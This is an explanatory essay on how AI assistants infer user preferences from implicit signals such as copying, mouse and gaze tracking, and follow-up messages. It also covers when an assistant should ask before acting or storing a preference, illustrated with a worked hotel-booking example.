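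More recent work applies these ideas to chatbots, whose users leave implicit feedback such as copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for estimating how much users like answers when the only evidence is whether they copied them.

The method assumes that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is disposed to act. She therefore liked every answer she copied, but an answer she didn't copy could belong to any of three groups: she liked it but wasn't disposed to act, she was disposed to act but didn't like it, or neither. Suppose users like 70% of 1,000 answers. The table shows how many fall into each group if users copy 10% or 90% of the answers they like.

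| Group | Copied? | 10% response propensity | 90% response propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, disposed to act | Yes | 70 | 630 |
| Liked, not disposed to act | No | 630 | 70 |
| Disliked, disposed to act | No | 30 | 270 |
| Disliked, not disposed to act | No | 270 | 30 |

With a propensity of 10%, users leave 930 answers uncopied and like 630 of them, so an uncopied answer has a 68% chance of being one they liked. With a propensity of 90%, they leave 370 uncopied and like only 70 of those, or 19%. If y is the probability that a user likes the answer and t is her response propensity, the general formula is:

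P(liked, given that she didn't copy it) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that people often copy a useful factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, however much they like it. Software that counts every uncopied answer as disliked would therefore wrongly infer that people dislike casual conversation.

ImplicitRM therefore trains two estimators, one for liking and one for response propensity. It uses their current estimates to calculate, for each uncopied answer, the probability that the user liked it. An answer with a 68% chance of being liked then counts as 68% of a liked example and 32% of a disliked one. The method adjusts both estimators to fit these weights, recalculates the weights and repeats.

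### How well does ImplicitRM work?

The researchers tested the method on simulated feedback. They took three datasets of rated answers and converted each rating to "liked" or "disliked". They then gave each answer a response propensity that depended on this label, and used it to draw at random whether a simulated user acted. The learner saw only this simulated feedback, and the researchers checked its predictions against the original ratings. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that each method predicted.

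| Dataset | Uncopied answers counted as disliked | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets by this measure, though another method had a smaller average error on two of them. Counting uncopied answers as disliked did the most harm when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, this approach trailed ImplicitRM by about 0.65 in R² when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, but by about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

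Both parts of the method contributed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the researchers removed the group of liked but uncopied answers, and to 0.65 when they stopped the method from learning how response propensity varied.

These results are good evidence that the method can recover preferences when feedback arises as it assumes. We don't know how well it would work with real users, who might copy a bad answer to show a colleague how bad it is. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that copies can be accidental and leave that problem to future work.

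The "unbiased" in the paper's title refers to a theorem that assumes the estimated probabilities of the groups equal the true ones. Under that assumption, ImplicitRM on average trains its estimator of liking towards the same target as if it knew which answers users liked. The assumption is demanding because, to get those probabilities right, the method must already have separated liking from response propensity, and the copies alone don't separate them.

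Suppose users copy 7% of a certain kind of answer. They might like 70% of these answers and copy 10% of the ones they like, or like 10% and copy 70% of those. The copying data would look the same, but an uncopied answer would have a 68% chance of being liked in the first case and a 3% chance in the second.

Repeating the training steps doesn't correct a wrong starting estimate when the method uses only that kind of answer. Suppose users copy 70 out of 1,000 answers. If the method starts by estimating that users like 10% of answers, it counts the 70 copied ones as liked, plus about 30 of the other 930. That makes 100, so the estimate stays at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it counts the 70 copied answers plus 630 of the others, and the estimate stays at 70%.

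Comparing different kinds of answer may help separate liking from response propensity, if the features that make people like an answer differ from those that make them copy it. The underlying language model may also help. In the main tests, ImplicitRM was built on a model already used to predict which answers people prefer, although it also did well with general-purpose models. With real users, the safest approach would probably be to get ratings for a random sample of uncopied answers.

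### Watching the mouse and the eyes

Users often copy or rate answers so rarely that an assistant can infer little when they do neither. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a user gives a thumbs-up to 2% of the answers she likes and to none of the others, the absence of a thumbs-up lowers a 70% chance that she liked an answer only to 69.6%.

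Chang and colleagues looked for evidence in what people do while they read. They paid online workers to question chatbots about topics of their choice, and about ten times a second they recorded mouse positions and webcam estimates of where each worker was looking. The final data cover 59 workers and include 695 tasks in which a worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better.

Software that saw only the text predicted these preferences about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A different kind of model reached 64% with mouse and gaze data, 63% with mouse data alone and 61% with gaze data alone. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data reflected their reading well mainly when answers were long, because workers had to scroll.

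The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and an AI judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.12 with predictions from text alone, by 0.35 with predictions from text and mouse data, and by 0.19 with predictions from text, mouse and gaze data. Gaze data seems to have added more noise than information at this stage.

Training on the workers' own stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. Only the predictions from mouse data came with confidence levels, which let the training emphasise the clearest cases. The difference therefore doesn't show that mouse data is a better guide to what people want than their own answers.

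This method can estimate a preference from movements even when the user never responds, so it doesn't treat silence as approval or disapproval. But it assumes that a silent user's movements mean the same as those of the workers, who had to rate every answer before they could ask another question. A user who doesn't have to rate answers may skim one she likes, take what she needs and leave. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

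### Learning from what users ask for next

A follow-up message can show what a user wants changed, which copying text or moving the mouse rarely does. Wang and colleagues' UPSHIFT method, described earlier, adjusts new answers using the average change across a user's past conversations.

Some of the improvement that Wang and colleagues found may have little to do with individual users. Answers adjusted with the user's own average would win only about 55% to 65% of comparisons against answers adjusted with a different simulated user's average, compared with roughly 80% against unadjusted answers. The check covered only five target users, but it suggests that many of the changes were ones that most of the simulated users wanted.

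*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train the model itself on users' follow-up messages. The method calculates the probability of each word in the original answer twice, with and without the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and replies that she wanted only yes or no. The words of the paragraph become less probable when the model has her reply as context, and training can use this difference to make the model less likely to write such paragraphs.

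Neither method has anything to compare when the user doesn't write again. UPSHIFT leaves these conversations out, so it averages over only those in which the user asked for something more. Suppose a user has 100 conversations, asks for a shorter answer in 10 of them, and leaves the other 90 after the first answer because its length was fine. UPSHIFT would learn only from the 10 and make her answers shorter in general.

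The best-performing version of UPSHIFT also depends on why a conversation ends. It compares the first answer with the last, which makes sense if users stop when they are satisfied. In the tests, every conversation had four rounds, so the simulated users never decided when to stop. A real user may stop because she has given up, and the method would still treat the last answer as an improvement.

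## When should an assistant store an inferred preference, and when should it ask?

If a user asks for shorter answers in ten conversations, an assistant can shorten the next answer, save "prefers short answers" for all later conversations, or ask her whether to save it. If the assistant guesses wrong about one answer, she has to send a follow-up message, but a wrong entry in its memory can affect every answer until someone removes it.

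### Three views of what to store

Some designers would rely mainly on behaviour, because there is so much of it. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems personalise, using social media records in which about 95% of the signals are implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. Recording behaviour takes none of the user's time, whereas asking for feedback can disrupt what she is doing, as Liu and colleagues point out. People can also be wrong about their own preferences. A traveller may say price matters most to her and then pay 40 euros extra for a balcony on every trip.

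Others would let only explicit statements become lasting preferences, because behaviour reflects what was easy as well as what the user wanted, and the assistant often decides what is easy. On this view, the assistant can use a user's bookings to help with the current trip, but should then discard what it inferred unless she confirms it. Otherwise, she may never learn that the entry exists, whereas she would recognise an instruction she wrote. The drawback is that someone who rarely states her preferences has to start again each time.

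Explicitly stated preferences can go out of date too. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (2026), Illingworth describes telling an AI research tool to find only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful work in the field then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, which the tool left out for months. Nothing looked like an error because the results were only missing some papers. After colleagues kept sending papers the tool should have found, Illingworth read its memory file and found the forgotten rule.

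A compromise is to use both kinds of evidence, give explicit statements more weight and let every entry expire. This is probably the most sensible approach, but someone has to choose the weights and expiry dates, and users may find a score harder to understand and correct than a written instruction.

### People satisfice when they answer questions

Asking the user doesn't always reveal what she wants, because people take shortcuts when answering questions, just as they do when choosing hotels. To answer carefully, she has to interpret the question, search her memory, combine what she remembers into a judgement and report it. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that when this takes a lot of effort, some survey respondents settle for a good enough answer. They may go through all the steps less thoroughly and give the first acceptable answer, or skip the searching and combining altogether.

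Krosnick's theory could explain why some survey respondents agree with whatever statement they hear, support keeping things as they are, or give every item in a list the same rating. It could also explain why some choose an answer because of its position. Someone reading a list may take the first reasonable option, while someone listening to one has little time to think about each option before hearing the next. A voice assistant that reads out five hotels could therefore get a different answer from one that shows them on a screen.

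Adding a "don't know" option only partly solves this. Some people choose it to save effort when they would otherwise have given an opinion, but without it, some people with no opinion pick the first or last answer. People may also agree out of politeness or to make a good impression, so satisficing isn't the only explanation for these habits.

Explicit statements are therefore less reliable than they first appear, but this doesn't make clicks more trustworthy, because people take similar shortcuts when they click. But the assistant can word a question so that it takes less effort to answer carefully. A user can easily say yes to "Do you like quiet hotels?" without considering what she would give up, so the assistant could instead ask, "Would you pay 20 euros more to be on a quiet street?"

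### When is a question worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that the assistant's inference is right, L the loss to the user if it acts on a wrong inference, and c the cost to her of answering a question. If she answers correctly, asking prevents the expected loss, so the assistant should ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a question takes half a minute of her time. She loses 10 minutes to a small mistake, like booking a room she has to change, and 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, to a large one, like booking a non-refundable week in the wrong town. The table compares an inference that is 73% likely to be right, as after the single silence in the earlier example, with one that is 99% likely to be right.

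| Confidence in the inference | Loss if wrong | Expected loss without asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 minutes | 2.7 minutes | Yes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 0.1 minutes | No |
| 73% | 1,000 minutes | 270 minutes | Yes |
| 99% | 1,000 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |

The assistant can skip the question only if it is more than 95% confident in the inferred preference when 10 minutes are at stake, and more than 99.95% confident when 1,000 minutes are.

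A wrong preference does more harm if the assistant saves it, because the assistant will use it repeatedly. If a wrong entry wastes 10 minutes of the traveller's time per trip and she takes 12 trips before noticing it, she loses 120 minutes. If the assistant is 99% confident in the preference, the expected loss from saving it is 1.2 minutes, which is more than the time the question would take. The assistant should therefore act on this inference once without asking, but ask before saving it.

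The rule covers only two options, asking and acting on the inference. Often the assistant can instead wait for more evidence. It can also act on the inference in a way that does little harm if the inference is wrong, such as moving quiet hotels slightly up the list rather than hiding the noisy ones.

### When frequent questions make answers careless

The rule also assumes that the user answers correctly. Suppose she automatically agrees with a share g of the inferences the assistant asks her to confirm, and considers the rest properly. A question can then correct a mistake only when she is paying attention, so the condition becomes:

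(1 − p) × (1 − g) × L > c

If she agrees automatically 90% of the time, asking about the 73% inference with 10 minutes at stake saves only 0.27 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. Asking about the 99% inference with 1,000 minutes at stake saves 1 minute and is still worthwhile. Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command 95% of the time after 50 or more prompts. If she agrees automatically that often, even the question about the 99% inference saves only as much time as it takes.

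Each question may also make her answer the others less carefully. Suppose the assistant makes 20 inferences a day, each 73% likely to be right and with 10 minutes at stake. Under the original rule, the assistant would ask about all of them. But suppose the share of questions she considers properly falls by 4 percentage points for each question asked that day. With 10 questions, she considers 60% of them properly, and asking saves her 11.2 minutes after subtracting the time she spends answering. With 20 questions, she considers only 20% properly, and asking saves her 0.8 minutes.

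With 20 questions, the assistant would do better to ask only half of them, even though each one still appears worthwhile on its own because it saves 0.54 minutes and takes 0.5. To see this, the assistant has to count the harm each question does to the other answers.

Users can also create stored preferences by telling an assistant to stop asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. Such a click is explicit, but a user may only want to dismiss the prompt, not approve every similar command in future.

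An automated check now replaces most of these prompts, but Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code also suspends users' broadest permissions while the check is on, so an earlier "always allow" doesn't cover every later action.

### How PersonaMem-v3 builds a profile

PersonaMem-v3 is a worked example of weighting evidence. Jiang and colleagues built profiles of 200 users from more than a million social media interactions over 30 days. Each user is a composite, because the dataset's creators pooled people with similar interests to protect their privacy. The records include the time and type of each response and the content's hashtags. Nearly 64% of the interactions are skips.

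For each like, dislike, lingering view or similar event, a language model proposes up to three preferences that might explain it, with a confidence score for each. The method then looks for other events that support each preference. An explicit event, such as a like or a save, adds 1 point, an implicit one adds 0.5, and contradictory evidence weakens the claim. The method never infers anything from a single skip, since the user may have been busy or distracted.

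| Type of preference | Points needed | Number of supporting events |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term, from explicit evidence | 20 | 20 |
| Long-term, from implicit evidence | 50 | 100 |
| Short-term | 3 | 3 explicit or 6 implicit |

The method discounts implicit evidence twice, and it takes five times as many implicit events as explicit ones to establish a long-term preference. Short-term preferences, such as an interest in a city before a trip, need less evidence but expire when the situation ends. The method treats an isolated contradiction as noise and repeated contradictions as a possible change of preference.

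Jiang and colleagues chose these numbers by testing them on their own data, and an assistant that books hotels couldn't simply copy them. Someone who books three hotels a year would need more than six years to reach 20 explicit events.

The method counts many similar skips in a short period as an explicit dislike. This is also questionable, because one distraction can cause all of them, just as one habit of ignoring messages can leave ten unanswered. Skips on different days, when the user was also stopping to read other posts, would be better evidence of dislike.

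The method also accepts dislikes at a lower initial confidence (0.55) than likes (0.75). If an assistant hides what users dislike, the threshold should probably be higher for dislikes, because a traveller can turn down a hotel she doesn't want but can't object to the assistant hiding one she never saw.

Jiang and colleagues used the profiles to test eight AI systems, and the best scored 53.7% overall. The tests penalise systems for relying on outdated preferences and for bringing up the same interest too often. GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% at tracking changed preferences when it kept and revised a written summary of the user. It scored 73.1% when it read the full history and 56.9% with Mem0, a commercial memory product that stores facts and retrieves those that seem relevant. How an assistant stores preferences can therefore greatly affect its performance, even with the same underlying model.

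The systems scored 73% to 78% when following users' requests for more or less of a topic, but 25% to 35% when predicting which post a user would engage with next. Both scores measure how close to the top of a list a system puts the right posts, but the lists differed, so some of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty. Even perfect predictions of engagement wouldn't show what users endorse.

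### What AI developers say their models should do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, accepts some reliance on Claude, but only the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case giving her the code is fine. If she has said she wants to improve her programming, Claude should take that into account. Even if she went on to accept a hundred answers, that wouldn't show that she no longer wanted to learn.

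The constitution also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. How often a user returns doesn't show which reason applies, as we saw with the two platforms whose sessions were equally long.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to infer some preferences that users haven't stated. For example, a programmer probably wants Claude to keep using the same programming language, even if she wouldn't think to mention it. But Claude shouldn't assume too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules in the constitution, and here they leave Claude to judge how much ambiguity justifies a question.

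OpenAI sets out its intentions in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published with a new version of the spec in October 2026, says models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One of the new version's five core values is supporting people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

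OpenAI said in March 2026 that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. It also expects agents to fill in details that users leave out while carefully controlling the effects on the outside world. This fits the rule for asking, since an agent can guess the format of a summary more safely than the dates of a flight.

These documents describe the companies' aims. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.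 Deciding whether three similar bookings justify storing a lasting preference would be one of those hard cases.

### Seeing and correcting what an assistant remembers

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok can remember things from earlier conversations, according to Vonk's *Which AI assistant?* (2026). Gemini does so for people who use a personal account and keep its activity setting on, and Perplexity users can turn off memory without turning off their search history. Claude's memory is on by default on every personal plan. People rarely change defaults, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a user who leaves memory on has approved each thing it remembers.

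Users have more control over standing instructions, which they write themselves and which apply to every conversation. ChatGPT limits these to 1,500 characters on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans. Several assistants also offer projects, which are folders with their own instructions and files. A traveller could keep work trips in one project and family holidays in another, so that her preference for small, quiet hotels near the station when she travels for work doesn't affect the family bookings.

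But users have to remember to check. Illingworth warns that asking the tool to state its rules would not have revealed the forgotten line about peer review. An assistant could help by mentioning an entry when it affects the results, so that the user can judge its effect then. For example, it could say, "I left out 12 hotels on busy streets because you chose quiet ones before. Show them?"

### The hotel booking from first record to deletion

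Suppose the two hotels the traveller turned down are on noisy streets and the third, which she booked, is on a quiet one. After this one booking, the assistant should record what happened, not what it infers she likes. The record should include the three hotels she read about, their order, the details she saw, the time of day and the purpose of the trip. It should list the other 37 hotels as unread, not rejected. It should also show that the assistant added breakfast and that she didn't reply.

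Under the earlier assumptions, the booking raises the probability that she cares about quiet from 50% to 70%. But if the third hotel was also cheaper or closer to the station, she may have booked it for that reason. More bookings won't help distinguish these reasons if quiet hotels always have the same other advantages.

On a later trip, the assistant can put two hotels that differ only in noise at the top of the list, in random order. Suppose that if she doesn't care about noise, she books whichever comes first 90% of the time. If she does care, she books the quiet hotel 95% of the time when it comes first and 80% when it comes second. The table shows how each booking changes the 70% estimate.

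| Order | She books | Probability that she cares about quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, noisy | Quiet | 71% |
| Noisy, quiet | Quiet | 95% |
| Noisy, quiet | Noisy | 34% |

A user's booking of a quiet hotel is strong evidence that she prefers quiet only if she had to pass over a similar noisy one to reach it. Reading about one more hotel takes her only three minutes. The assistant should tell her that it sometimes varies the order of the hotels, and it shouldn't put one it expects her to dislike in a top position just to see what she does.

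At 95% confidence, the assistant can list quiet hotels a little higher without asking. It should ask before it saves a lasting preference, because a 5% chance of losing 120 minutes is an average loss of 6 minutes. It could ask: "The Park is on a quiet street and costs 140 euros. The Station is on a busy street and costs 120. Which should I book?" If the user chooses the Park, the assistant can then ask whether to remember this preference for work trips, for all trips or not at all.

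If she picks work trips, the entry might read: "On work trips, paid 20 euros more for a quiet street. Based on two bookings and her answer in May." This is more useful than "likes quiet hotels" because it records the price difference and the kind of trip. She can also see what the entry is based on if she wants to correct it.

The assistant shouldn't save a preference for breakfast. If her silence makes it 73% likely that she wants breakfast, there is a 27% chance that she doesn't. A week of breakfast costs 105 euros, so adding it again without asking would waste about 28 euros on average, assuming it is worth nothing to her if she doesn't want it. Answering the question would take her half a minute, which is almost certainly worth less than that. If she says she always wants breakfast on work trips, the assistant can save that and stop asking.

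Her tastes may change, so the entry about quiet needs an expiry date, perhaps a year after the last good evidence for it. Booking a quiet hotel should extend that date only if she also considered a noisy one. Otherwise the entry could keep being renewed just because every hotel on her list was quiet.

The assistant should also reconsider the entry when she acts against it. Suppose its estimate is 95%, and on a work trip she books a noisy hotel listed just above a similar quiet one. With the figures above, the estimate falls to 81%. If she does this again, the estimate falls to 48%, and the assistant should drop the entry or ask her about it. Booking a noisy hotel near the beach for a vacation with the children wouldn't count, because the entry covers only work trips.

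If she deletes the entry herself, the assistant should stop using it at once, however many bookings support it. It should also remember not to infer the same preference again from those bookings, or the entry could reappear before her next trip.
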